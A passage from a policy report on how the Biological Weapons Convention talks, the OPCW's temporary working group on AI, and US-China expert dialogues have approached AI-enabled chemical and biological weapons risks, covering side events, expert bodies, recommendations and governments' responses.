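IAP concluded that the two meetings had succeeded as a proof of concept, both in bringing such a body together and in simulating its discussions. The exercise shows that scientists from countries with poor political relations, including Iran and the United States, can produce an agreed account of a difficult subject in two days. But IAP was judging its own project, and the exercise avoided most of the problems of the real negotiations. IAP chose the subject and the participants, whereas governments would nominate members of the real body. Participants did not have to agree on advice, and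 no government had to act on what they wrote. The exercise is strong evidence that the scientific work is feasible, but it provides little evidence about whether governments can agree on how to organise it.

### From Trieste to Geneva

The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) presented the results in Geneva on 11 December 2024, during the Working Group's fifth session. Twenty-six people attended in person and more than 50 online, according to IAP's news item *BWC*. Those in the room came from countries including Australia, China, India, Pakistan and Türkiye, and representatives of Iran and Pakistan questioned the panel. IAP's Peter McGrath, who had chaired the Trieste meeting, concluded that the idea of an advisory board needed more work before, and perhaps while, governments set one up.

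The following August, NTI held two side events during the Working Group's session. NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) announced one of them, a lunchtime discussion of the AIxBio Global Forum's July statement. It took place on 13 August, the day the Working Group turned to scientific and technological developments. In the formal discussion, however, many delegates did not want the draft to refer to particular technologies. According to CBW Events, they preferred "technology-agnostic" wording that would still make sense after science had moved on. They had a good reason, since the convention has lasted partly because it names no technologies. Their preference made it unlikely that even a very persuasive event would get AI mentioned in the draft.

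The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the BWC's support unit have used online briefings instead. UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) covered AI design tools on 26 November 2025. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) covered general-purpose AI on 5 February 2026, four days before the Working Group's eighth session. The organisers wanted the second briefing to inform the work of the "Friends of the Chair" on science, who help the chair find and draft compromises. Online briefings suit small delegations better than lunchtime meetings in Geneva because officials can join from their capitals.

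The December 2025 session was the busiest for side events. On 10 December the NTS Centre, part of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, presented two reports on biosecurity in Southeast Asia, covering regional risks and the information that BWC members exchange each year to build confidence. The centre's summary of the event does not mention AI. The next day SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the British foreign ministry hosted an event on how AI and other new technologies could support the ban on biological weapons. The UN's timetable for *AI and the BWC* (2025) shows another session that morning, lasting 45 minutes, with no host listed.

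### The American event on AI and verification

The most politically significant side event took place on 15 December 2025. In September, President Donald Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was a surprise because the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001 and had been reluctant to discuss verification since. The administration published no paper explaining the idea, so diplomats hoped to learn more in Geneva.

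The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, as the main speaker. Its first discussion question was what exactly AI is. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a critical account by someone with 29 years' experience of BWC meetings, describes the event. DiNanno listed ways AI might help, such as filling in the annual information forms, flagging worrying research, detecting incidents early and screening DNA orders. He spoke about verification mainly in his last paragraph, and did not connect it to AI there. Officials from the departments of War, Health and Human Services, and Energy then described other uses of AI and hardly mentioned verification.

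A representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone could show that an AI verification system works and maintain confidence in it. The speakers avoided the question, according to The Trench. Guthrie had raised similar problems in his report for CBW Events a week earlier. If governments trained a shared system on classified information, the system might leak it. A state accused of cheating would also be unlikely to accept the verdict of a system whose reasoning nobody could inspect.

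The United States did not submit a working paper on the proposal to the December meetings, so negotiators had no text to discuss or amend. When delegates debated verification in February 2026, the US delegation wanted future talks to focus on the articles that ban biological weapons and require states to destroy existing ones. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) does not mention AI in its account of that debate. The side event showed that senior American officials were interested in the convention, since under secretaries rarely attend BWC meetings, but even a powerful government gets little from a side event if it does not follow up with a text.

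UNIDIR (2026) reported more practical work on verification from two smaller dialogues that it and the support unit held on 20 and 21 August 2026, during the ninth session. At one, researchers from two Hamburg universities described an early project that uses AI to detect when someone has replaced the bacteria in an industrial process with a different strain, while protecting the company's trade secrets. King's College London and VERTIC, a non-profit specialising in verification, had mapped hypothetical routes to a biological weapon and the signs an inspector might see along each. They found that the information BWC members now exchange would not reveal some of those signs. RAND presented a graded risk scale for AI design tools.

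The table lists the events with known subjects and organisers for which the speakers, or the lack of a published list, can be established.

| Date | Host | Subject | Speakers | AI developer among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably December 2023 | NTI | AI and the life sciences | None listed | Unknown |
| 11 December 2024 | IAP | Results of the Trieste exercise | Ljupco Gjorgjinski, María Garzón Maceda and Peter Babigumira Ahabwe | No |
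| 13 August 2025 | NTI | The Forum's statement | Ayodotun Bobadoye (Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium), Nikki Teran (Emerging Technology Solutions) and Brian Tse (Concordia AI) | No |
| 26 November 2025, online | UNIDIR and the BWC support unit | AI design tools | Cassidy Nelson (Centre for Long-Term Resilience), Sana Zakaria (RAND Europe), Geoffrey Otim (SynBio Africa) and Yensi Flores Bueso (University College Cork) | No |
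| 10 December 2025 | NTS Centre | Biosecurity in the Asia-Pacific | Mely Caballero-Anthony and Jeselyn (NTS Centre), Filippa Lentzos (King's College London) and Kiwako Tanaka (Toyo Eiwa University) | No |
| 15 December 2025 | United States | AI and verification | Thomas DiNanno and officials from three other departments | No |
| 5 February 2026, online | UNIDIR and the BWC support unit | Frontier AI | Friederike Grosse-Holz (EU AI Office), Hamza Chaudhry (Future of Life Institute), Brian Tse (Concordia AI) and Cecil Abungu (University of Cambridge) | No |

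Of these events, only IAP's has a published attendance figure. None of the named speakers came from a company that builds AI models. Brian Tse, who spoke twice, had the closest link to one, since Concordia AI has worked with the developer Z.AI. Company staff may have been in the audience, but the panels included no developer whom diplomats could ask what its models can do.

### The negotiations on a science and technology mechanism

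At the 2022 Review Conference, member states decided to develop a mechanism for reviewing scientific developments and advising governments about them. To reach consensus in the final week, they removed most of the details and left the Working Group to supply them.

Delegates had earlier disagreed over whether to create a small committee of selected experts or a body open to experts from every member state. Most came to support the hybrid, which gave each side much of what it wanted. By December 2024 the chair had drafted a decision covering the hybrid and a second mechanism, for international cooperation and assistance, which a special conference could have adopted in 2025. Near the end of the session in which IAP held its side event, Russia blocked the plan by interpreting the Working Group's mandate in a way that the plan's supporters did not share. Thirty-nine countries, including the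 United States, backed a paper setting out their own interpretation, but a special conference would have needed consensus.

CBW Events reports that neither mechanism is likely to pass without the other, which makes agreement harder. The cooperation mechanism would help countries obtain training, equipment and other support for peaceful biology, which many developing countries consider at least as important as security. Disputes over sanctions and export controls, some of them decades old, can therefore delay the creation of a scientific committee.

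Ambassador Meyer circulated the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) in October 2025 and shortened it before the December session. Delegates read its general section on science on 8 and 9 December, before that week's side events on AI. When the session closed on 12 December, they were still working on the annex on cooperation and had not reached the annex on the science mechanism.

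Delegates made faster progress in 2026. The table combines what they provisionally agreed in February with the changes they made in August, both as reported by CBW Events.

| Feature | Position after the August 2026 session |
|---|---|
| Structure | A Review Group open to experts from all member states, and a smaller Reporting Committee |
| Committee | Up to 25 experts, who serve as individuals and not as representatives of governments |
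| Money | Member states' regular dues pay for the committee's experts; temporary working groups can also use voluntary contributions |
| Temporary working groups | Groups that study one subject for a specific time, normally with 60 days' notice before the first meeting |
| Reports | A report to member states every year, and a five-year compilation for each Review Conference |
| Still open | The role of consensus, and the powers of the annual meeting of member states |

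The argument about consensus matters a great deal for a subject like AI. Scientists often use "consensus" to mean broad agreement, but in diplomacy it means that nobody objects, so one dissenter could keep a finding out of a report. In February, many of the delegates who wanted consensus reports accepted that a report could set out the experts' different views. Such a report would have suited the Trieste participants, who disagreed about how dangerous AI is but agreed on how to describe their disagreement.

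The mechanism could also give AI developers a more regular way to take part in the convention's work. A government could nominate a company scientist, a temporary working group on AI could draw on company expertise, or the mechanism's chair could approve someone as an observer. The Trieste report also suggested that an advisory body should talk to industry. Company scientists would have to declare their conflicts of interest, but as of August delegates had not decided what should happen to an expert who failed to do so. The draft does not guarantee that the mechanism will study AI, since member states would choose its broad themes.

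The final session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week and to give the new mechanisms enough people and money, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He warned that AI and other technologies were making biology's destructive potential easier to reach. If delegates agree on the report, the 2027 Review Conference must still adopt it. Meyer said in August that the group might need to find ways for that conference to put some decisions into effect immediately, since they could otherwise have to wait until the next one in 2032.

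Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told the August session that the whole process "risks imploding" without agreement. CBW Events reports that a few delegates have privately begun to wonder whether scientific advice might fit better under another treaty, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol against the use of biological weapons.

### How much influence the side events can have had

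The timing suggests that side events did little to shape the mechanism. An advisory process had already been proposed in a working paper for the BWC's 2020 meetings, and UNIDIR published a study of the options in June 2021, more than two years before IAP tested the hybrid. When delegates settled on "up to 25" members in February 2026, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board already had 25. UNIDIR's dialogue on how to design the mechanism, where speakers discussed that board's membership, came six months later. Delegates had also agreed on annual reports the day before the August dialogues began.

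A better argument for influence is that two speakers at IAP's side event also served as Friends of the Chair in the Working Group. Ljupco Gjorgjinski held that role at the time of the event. Peter Babigumira Ahabwe of Uganda, who was a vice-chair in Trieste, was one of the Friends on science by August 2025. Papers by the Friends on science supplied much of the chair's December 2024 proposal. The Trieste exercise may well have given Ahabwe practical experience to draw on when he advised other delegates. But both men were on the panel because they already knew the subject and supported the idea, so their presence is weak evidence that the event persuaded anyone.

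Information about AI also cannot resolve most of the remaining disputes. Russia and Iran have raised the main objections in recent sessions, and the arguments concern consensus, sanctions and the powers of future meetings. In August the United States was the only country that would not accept wording on the geographical and gender balance of the experts. Money is another obstacle. The first phase of strengthening the convention would cost an estimated two to three times its current budget, according to CBW Events. A diplomat convinced by a side event that AI is an urgent problem could still have instructions to block the proposed text.

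How to handle disagreement among experts is one open question on which outside advice could still help. Speakers at UNIDIR's August dialogue said that, in their experience, openly recording dissenting views can be more useful than forcing a common position. According to UNIDIR, they also advised scientists to write short briefs in language diplomats can use. Both points apply directly to the text that negotiators still had to finish in December.

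Side events may do more good by educating diplomats, who change posts every few years. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations had worked hard to teach delegates how scientific advice works. By February 2026, only a handful of the national delegates Guthrie saw had been through that training, and he thought some of the speeches clearly showed the lack of experience. Regular briefings could teach new delegates as others leave, provided enough delegations attend. IAP's account of its 2024 event lists ten countries and the EU among the attendees, while the convention has 189 members.

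## How has the chemical weapons watchdog brought AI experts in?

The OPCW already had a scientific body it could put to work on AI while BWC members were still negotiating the terms of one. In under two years it went from a two-day meeting with ten outside experts to a 120-page report with 16 recommendations. A scientist from Google DeepMind and a representative of Chemical.AI, a company that makes AI tools for chemists, helped write the report.

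The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board noted the growth of shared chemical databases in 2012 and gave AI and big data their own section in a 2018 report to member states. The board held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, called the April 2024 meeting to learn what AI could do and where it was heading. According to AiXist (2025), a civil society consortium on AI and existential risks, IBM, Google DeepMind and the consultancy Accenture took part.

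At the end of May 2024, the board recommended creating a temporary working group on AI (OPCW, 2024). Arias announced in July that he would do so, and the group started work on 1 January 2025.

### The Rabat conference

Before the working group began, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference on AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention in Rabat from 22 to 24 October 2024. They reported 200 attendees in a joint press release (OPCW, 2024), while the working group later reported 190. According to both sources, 46 of the 193 member states were represented.

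The OPCW's conference programme, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists China, France, Germany, Qatar, South Korea and the UK as supporters of the event. It credits any donor that gave at least €2,500, so the list is better evidence of wide interest than of who provided most of the money. The subject also drew governments that rarely agree at the OPCW. An American assistant secretary of state gave a keynote speech on the first day, and a Russian diplomat sat on a panel about AI's challenges to the treaty on the second.

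Joana Iljazi, Google DeepMind's head engineer for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, moderated the opening technical session, whose speakers included people from IBM and Chemical.AI. But nobody from a company that builds AI models sat on the panels about AI governance, chemical terrorism or the challenges to the treaty. Developers mainly took part in discussions of what AI can do for chemistry, and governments, academics and the chemical industry discussed most of the policy without them.

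Seven side events took place on the last afternoon. Alexander Ghionis of the Harvard Sussex Program, which studies chemical and biological weapons, spoke about why and where people might misuse AI. Chemical.AI demonstrated ways to use AI to design and make molecules, and a researcher from the Korea Military Academy presented a method for identifying new chemicals.

The press release lists general themes, such as the need for international cooperation and for African countries to share in the benefits of AI, but no specific proposals. The conference may have mattered more because of the people it brought together. Ten of the working group's 15 members had spoken at, moderated or taken notes for a session in Rabat. The OPCW may have found some of them there, or it may have invited people it already had in mind for the group.

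### The AI Research Challenge

In mid-2024 the OPCW also launched the AI Research Challenge, a competition for AI projects that would help it carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The EU and the UK funded the competition, according to *What are the initiatives of OPCW to free the world*.

A technical team chose four projects on identifying chemicals and on chemical forensics, which uses traces of a substance to help work out where it came from. The projects are meant to test whether AI could do this work well enough to help the OPCW. In March 2026 the EU was still waiting for the final report. The competition gave AI researchers a practical reason to work with the OPCW, but it did not address safeguards on the AI tools that companies sell or publish.

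### China's workshop in Shanghai

China and the OPCW held the next large meeting, a workshop on AI and chemical safety and security, in Shanghai from 17 to 20 June 2025. The OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) records 39 participants from 28 member states and 12 experts from industry, research institutions and the United Nations. In *Statement by Ambassador TAN Jian* (2025), China's ambassador reported nearly 50 participants from 29 countries, 80 per cent of them from the Global South. He may have counted some of the experts as participants, which would explain most of the difference.

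Zhang Yunming, a Chinese vice minister of industry, urged countries to deepen their exchanges on new technologies within the convention, according to MLex's *China urges global exchanges on emerging tech to bolster chemical weapons convention* (2025). He also made recommendations on using AI to support the treaty. China has an interest in the subject. According to Tan, it has the world's largest chemical industry and pays more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget. Tan also wants the OPCW to "keep to its technical nature" and opposes giving it a larger role in deciding who has used chemical weapons. A workshop on industrial safety and training fits that position.

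Much of the programme covered the benefits of AI. Speakers described robots that patrol chemical plants and take over dangerous inspections, and participants visited a chemical industrial park. Organisers presented China's system of AI regulation as a case study. Participants raised concerns about data privacy, lost jobs and the widening gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it.

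In a session on terrorism, experts warned that AI tools for drug discovery could also help someone create toxic chemicals. In an earlier session on research, a presenter had demonstrated an online tool that proposes ways to make known and unknown compounds. Such tools became one of the working group's main concerns.

The workshop was the OPCW's first training programme on AI for member states, and the organisation promised to hold one every year. It also planned to add AI to its existing courses and to its annual meetings with the chemical industry. A four-day workshop on much the same subject opened in Hangzhou on 1 September 2026. Another vice minister, Xie Yuansheng, offered there to help develop "AI public goods" for the prohibition of chemical weapons and to help developing countries improve their digital skills, according to People's Daily's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating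 AI public goods* (2026).

### Who sat on the working group

The Temporary Working Group on AI had three members from the Scientific Advisory Board and 12 from outside it, according to Hotchkiss and Mousannif's briefing, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. Most were university scientists. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of Accenture chaired the group, and Hajar Mousannif, a professor at Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco, was vice-chair.

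The group's report lists two members from companies that develop AI, Michael Kuiper of Google DeepMind and Arthur Li of Chemical.AI. Kuiper may have joined the group before he joined DeepMind, because the Rabat programme, eight months before the group's Shanghai meeting, listed him as a scientist at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. He led the subgroup on chemical synthesis and automation, which dealt with the risks most relevant to developers.

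The full group met in The Hague from 9 to 11 April 2025 (OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting*, 2025), in Shanghai in June, and in the Netherlands again from 16 to 18 September (OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting*, 2025). Members also met online every two weeks between March and November. They heard 26 presentations from OPCW staff, one another and invited experts, including Iljazi and people from IBM and Nvidia. Four subgroups drafted findings, which the full group then agreed on by consensus. The United States and the EU helped pay for the work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting.

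Members assessed the science and left political decisions to the Director-General and member states. This probably made consensus easier to reach. It also meant they did not have to decide who would pay to carry out their recommendations or how governments should treat a company that ignored them.

### How AI could weaken the controls

An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a design, as experts in Munich and Trieste had pointed out about biology. The working group concluded that AI can now do some of the planning. Retrosynthesis tools work backwards from a chemical to possible ways of making it, and scientists use them to develop medicines and other products. Some are available to anyone, with few or no identity checks, and others run on the user's own computer.

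The group cited a 2022 study in which a commercial drug-discovery model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. The study is good evidence that a tool built to find medicines can be used for harm, but much weaker evidence that someone could make a weapon that way, because the predictions may be wrong and making a weapon also takes materials and skill.

Automation could remove part of that remaining obstacle. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and the owner's machines carry out the experiment. In a self-driving laboratory, AI also chooses which experiment to try next. The group cited a RAND study that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. Most of these machines are still in advanced research centres, but they are becoming easier to buy and use.

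Governments often look for suspicious purchases of chemicals or equipment, but a cloud laboratory's customer may buy neither. The company that runs the laboratory could check its customers and their requests, much as DNA suppliers do. Without such checks, governments would lose an important warning sign.

The law has fewer gaps. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) gives Arias's view that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its origin or method of production. A poison that AI had helped design would therefore already be illegal under the treaty. The main difficulty is noticing a new substance in time. The strictest checks apply to chemicals on the treaty's lists, and the group warned that thousands of related substances may fall outside them.

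### What the OPCW could do with AI

The working group was at least as interested in the benefits of AI as in the risks. Member states send the OPCW declarations about their chemical industries, and its staff use these to plan inspections. It carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. The group thought AI could translate the declarations, turn them into searchable data and point out inconsistencies, as long as a person checks the results. AI could also help identify chemicals from instrument readings and create realistic training exercises for inspectors.

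| Area | Number of recommendations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 2 | Assess progress in AI regularly; study automated laboratories with their developers |
| Outreach | 4 | List the companies that sell chemical AI; work with developers and journals; agree on signs of misuse |
| Verification | 3 | Use AI to process declarations and identify chemicals |
| Staff, tools and training | 5 | Hire data scientists; build a secure chatbot; simulate chemical plants and accidents |
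| Help for member states | 2 | Offer training; pair countries that have advanced AI with those that do not |

Half of the 16 recommendations, those in the third and fourth rows, are about the OPCW's own tools, staff and preparations. This is understandable, since the organisation has no authority over anyone else's software.

In one of the eight, the group wanted the OPCW to explore using AI to look for unfamiliar chemical threats, and for ways of making known ones that existing controls might miss. This could help inspectors prepare, but the results would be an information hazard of the kind that worried the planners of the AIxBio Global Forum. The OPCW would have to decide which governments, if any, could see them. Storing them safely would also be difficult because the OPCW is, by its own account, a frequent target of sophisticated cyberattacks.

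### Reaching the developers of chemical AI

The working group's most direct proposal for companies was that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of those offering AI for planning chemical synthesis, and pay special attention to tools that the public can use without any verification. Staff would then contact those companies, explain the convention and encourage them to add safeguards.

The group described three possible safeguards. A company could verify a user's identity, and sometimes their employer and purpose, before giving access to advanced functions. It could also filter out attempts to design banned or especially dangerous chemicals. Before releasing a model, it could test whether the model would significantly help someone planning serious harm. Verifying users resembles NTI's framework for managed access to biological tools, and both approaches are weaker when people can download the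 software.

The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it can ask companies to check users but cannot require them to. Governments can require these checks, because the treaty obliges each member state to adopt national measures to carry it out. A good list might help governments decide where rules are needed by showing which companies already have safeguards.

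Li's company could have been on such a list. He gave the group first-hand knowledge of the business, but his presence also gave a supplier a say in the advice on suppliers. There is no sign that he weakened that advice, but the group asked the OPCW to raise awareness and promote good practice, and did not suggest naming companies that refuse to cooperate.

A second proposal was to draw up a list of warning signs with help from specialists in member states. Possible signs include unusual patterns of requests to a synthesis tool, or someone acquiring toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. National authorities may be able to spot the purchases, but usually only the company that runs the tool can see the requests. The list would be most useful if companies helped write it and agreed on when to report a customer. Many honest chemists also study toxic substances or test new compounds in quick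 succession, so a crude list could produce many false alarms.

The group also recommended partnerships with AI developers, chemists, publishers and scientific journals. The OPCW has partnered successfully with chemists, for example through The Hague Ethical Guidelines on the responsible practice of chemistry. Software engineers are harder to reach that way, because many do not belong to chemical societies or read their journals. The group noted that traditional outreach no longer reaches all the relevant people.

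The group gave general-purpose models less attention in its recommendations. It recognised the concern that these models could make chemical weapons easier to design, and it described the work of the Frontier Model Forum. But it did not recommend that the OPCW help companies or AI safety institutes test the models for chemical risks. This looks like a missed opportunity, because few organisations know more about chemical weapons than the OPCW, and Hersman and Nelson argue that biological tests are a poor substitute for chemical ones.

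### How governments responded

On 10 March 2026, Arias told the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states that oversees the OPCW's work, about the finished report. He called it relevant and up to date but had not yet endorsed it. The Scientific Advisory Board first had to adopt it formally, and the board's next session was due from 5 to 8 May. Arias's term ended on 24 July, so his successor will have to carry out most of what member states accept.

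At least eight delegations, including China, France, Algeria and Bangladesh, spoke about new technologies at the same session, according to a list of statements (OPCW, 2026). Germany was one of the most enthusiastic. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, its deputy representative called the recommendations well balanced and said he looked forward to concrete steps from the OPCW's staff (Korczynski, 2026). He also welcomed a new AI adviser post, a first step towards the expertise the working group wanted.

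The European Union (2026) also welcomed the report and offered to consider more funding. It wanted outside experts and civil society to remain involved. India (2026) was more cautious and only "took note" of the recommendations, which in diplomatic language falls short of welcoming them. It asked for consultations among member states before the OPCW carried them out. India wanted people to keep control of verification, and it raised questions about data security, cost and the effect on the organisation's other priorities. It also suggested using the Trusted AI Commons from the New Delhi summit.

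India's question about money is serious. Late payments from member states forced the OPCW to take €3 million from its reserves in 2025, and Arias warned that rising travel costs and poor security might prevent it from completing its inspections in 2026. Spending on data scientists and secure computers would have to compete with inspections for funds. Voluntary contributions could help, but donors may be more willing to pay for a new detection tool than for years of routine contact with software companies.

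The parts of the report that would affect AI developers most have so far had the least public discussion. None of the three statements covers the proposed list of companies or how the OPCW should approach developers. Korczynski mentioned partnerships with AI and chemistry communities in general terms, but he said more about using AI within the organisation.

### Statements from civil society

Non-governmental groups can address the OPCW's annual Conference of the States Parties, and some have spoken there about AI. At the November 2024 session, Animesh Roul of the Society for the Study of Peace and Conflict and Emad Kiyaei of AiXist called for proactive measures against threats that AI could create, while noting that it could also improve verification and monitoring (*The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Weapons Regulation*, 2024).

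A year later AiXist summarized the OPCW's work for the conference, including the expert meeting, the Rabat conference and the working group. The statements kept the subject in front of member states, but they could not have prompted the OPCW to take it up, because Arias had announced the working group four months before the first statement.

Governments also used these gatherings. China planned a side event on the Shanghai workshop for the first day of the July 2025 Executive Council, and the Republic of Korea's *Agenda Item 21* (2025) praised the Scientific Advisory Board's work on AI at the conference that November. Unlike at the time of the Geneva side events, an expert group was already at work and would soon give the same delegates something to discuss.

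### Why the OPCW could go further, and who was missing

The OPCW moved faster than the BWC mainly because its Director-General could create the working group himself, so no single government could block it the way Russia had blocked the BWC's science mechanism. The OPCW also had a laboratory and technology centre, staff who could organise meetings, and long experience of working with industry.

These advantages helped the OPCW most in producing advice. To act on that advice, it needs money and political support from its members, who disagree bitterly about alleged chemical attacks in Syria and Ukraine. Those disputes may not block the technical recommendations, since China and the United States both supported the working group and better software for reading declarations doesn't threaten any member's position.

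The OPCW was more successful than the organisers of BWC side events at getting AI companies to take part, but the same few names keep appearing.

| Activity | People from companies that develop AI |
|---|---|
| Expert meeting, April 2024 | Staff of Google DeepMind and IBM, according to AiXist |
| Rabat conference, October 2024 | Joana Iljazi (Google DeepMind), Teodoro Laino (IBM) and Arthur Li (Chemical.AI), as moderator or speakers |
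| Working group members, 2025 | Michael Kuiper (Google DeepMind) and Arthur Li (Chemical.AI) |
| Working group's invited speakers, 2025 | Joana Iljazi (Google DeepMind), Teodoro Laino (IBM), Stanisław Jastrzębski (molecule.one), Simon See (Nvidia) and Ning Xia (Chemical.AI) |

Companies that make specialised chemistry tools were fairly well represented. Among the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, only Google DeepMind appeared. The Rabat programme does not name most of the audience, so others may have sent staff there, but none of their employees had a listed role. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were also missing, even though China hosted one of the group's meetings and one member came from a Chinese research academy.

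Each company has information only about its own users and sets its own safeguards, so Google DeepMind's staff could explain how their company approaches chemical risks, but not how often OpenAI's filters stop a suspicious request or what Anthropic's tests had found. The working group used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help draft its report, but nobody from Anthropic was a member or an invited speaker.

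## What have unofficial dialogues between American, Chinese and other experts agreed?

American and Chinese specialists also meet outside the treaty bodies, in dialogues run by think tanks, universities and non-profits. At least five of these have touched on AI and biological weapons, but only two have produced a joint text devoted to biology. One, from a dialogue on military AI, is a list of 20 recommendations to governments. The other is a seven-point statement by NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA).

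### From weapons tests to biology

INHR and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, run the first dialogue. They call it trilateral because it has an American, a Chinese and an "international" delegation. According to INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), the participants include retired generals, diplomats and people from the private sector. They come from 13 countries: China, Denmark, France, India, Ireland, Korea, Norway, Poland, Russia, Sweden, Switzerland, the UK and the United States. The charity Founders Pledge funded the dialogue.

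DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) is probably the best account of how the dialogue works. DefenseScoop did not name the organisers, but the place, month and subjects match INHR's description. Participants took up AI in about 2018. The Americans found that their Chinese counterparts preferred broad principles, so they used hypothetical cases to show the limits of those principles. In one case, an AI-controlled weapon mistakenly kills another country's pilot. Participants soon saw that neither side would believe the death was an accident unless the weapon's owner had tested its safety extensively beforehand and could show the results.

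This led to work on testing. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) sets out 22 practices that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed after nearly two years of discussion. A former US official had told DefenseScoop that standards for investigating accidents could be practical and help make weapons safer. The final text recommends that governments "consider establishing" such standards. The biological recommendations contain similar compromises.

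The AIxBio working group started in May 2024 and met in Thailand, the United States and online. During 2025 its members met other specialists at the AI for Good summit and a BWC meeting in Geneva, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The original plan covered chemical as well as biological weapons, according to DefenseScoop. The heading of the last group of recommendations still refers to "chem-bio threats", but none of the 20 recommendations is specifically about chemical weapons.

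INHR scheduled the launch of the recommendations for 12 December 2025 at the Palais des Nations in Geneva. INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity* (2025) lists the speakers as Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University, Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Lieutenant General R. S. Panwar of the United Service Institution of India. The BWC Working Group's session also closed on 12 December, so the recommendations came too late to affect its reading of the draft's general section on science, but delegates could still use them in 2026.

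### What the 20 recommendations ask for

The recommendations cover general-purpose models as well as models trained on biological data. They deal only with dangers that could have a global impact.

| Group | Number | Most specific requests | Key wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and awareness | 3 | Investors train AI start-ups in biosecurity as a condition of funding | "Encourage" |
| Evaluation and testing | 8 | Regular safety evaluations for the gravest risks | "Require" |
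| | | Limits on releasing the weights of some models trained on sensitive biological data | "Consider whether and how" |
| National governance | 5 | Screening of DNA orders | "Establish" |
| International cooperation | 4 | A national contact point for other governments | "Create or designate" |
| | | A scientific mechanism for the BWC | "Considering the creation" |

Some form of "consider" softens five of the 20 items: those on what should happen when a model fails a test, incentives for safety work, open release of models, mandatory rules, and the BWC mechanism. Most of these would require a government to restrict developers or spend money. "Explore" appears only in the introduction, in a request that governments "explore and undertake" action in all four areas. The introduction also applies "consider" to the whole list, so even the firmest items are suggestions.

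Under the recommendation on regular evaluations, governments should require the tests but need only "actively consider" the consequences when a test reveals a worrying ability. The if–then rules that participants discussed in Paris would settle the response in advance. Such rules are harder to negotiate but give developers a clearer reason to prepare.

INHR gives more detail on how to run the tests. It says governments should be able to carry out or oversee "red-teaming", in which specialists try to make a system do harm, and "blue-teaming", in which others fix the weaknesses. Testers should not check a model's dangerous answer in a laboratory if doing so might create something dangerous. If necessary, they should work with companies to develop safe substitute experiments. INHR also wants evaluators to test combinations of models, robots and other tools. This fits the trend that Teran considered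 most important in the Forum's first horizon scan, because a model that looks harmless alone may be more capable when it can operate specialised software.

Open release was evidently a difficult subject. INHR asks governments to analyse the benefits and risks of different ways of releasing a model, then to consider when it "might be appropriate" to regulate open-source models. It then suggests they consider limiting access to some weights. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so a firm limit would have affected Chinese companies more than the best-known American ones. That may explain the caution, though many Western scientists also defend open release.

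The request on DNA is firmer. It covers commercial suppliers, their customers and the manufacturers of desktop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. Suppliers can't check a laboratory that never orders from them, so rules for these machines would close an important gap. INHR says the policies "could include" customer checks and screening of orders, but does not say whether they should be law.

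Each government would also choose an institution as its technical contact for other governments, and one to connect its own security, health and AI bodies. The same institution could presumably do both jobs. This is probably the cheapest of the specific proposals. If a company in one country found that a user in another was seeking help with a pathogen, for example, officials would already know whom to call. INHR also wants governments to regularly exchange information about threats, to support cooperation against terrorism.

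INHR recommended that governments consider creating a mechanism for scientific advice under the BWC, but member states were already negotiating one. A proposal on the role of consensus in the mechanism's reports would have been more useful to delegates in Geneva.

### Who endorsed them

The December 2025 version lists 14 organisations. An undated and apparently later copy of INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* lists 15.

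| Country given by INHR | Endorsing organisations in the 15-name list |
|---|---|
| China | Tianjin University Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy; Horizon Insights Center; Photosynthesis and Environment Laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| China and Singapore | Concordia AI |
| Hong Kong | AI Safety Asia |
| United States | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security; Council on Strategic Risks; Sentinel Bio |
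| United States and Switzerland | INHR |
| Switzerland | International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) |
| Belgium and Switzerland | Pour Demain |
| Guinea and Switzerland | Centre du Commerce International pour le Développement (CECIDE) |
| India | United Service Institution of India |
| Poland | Alethia XAI |
| United Kingdom | Ailurus Ltd |

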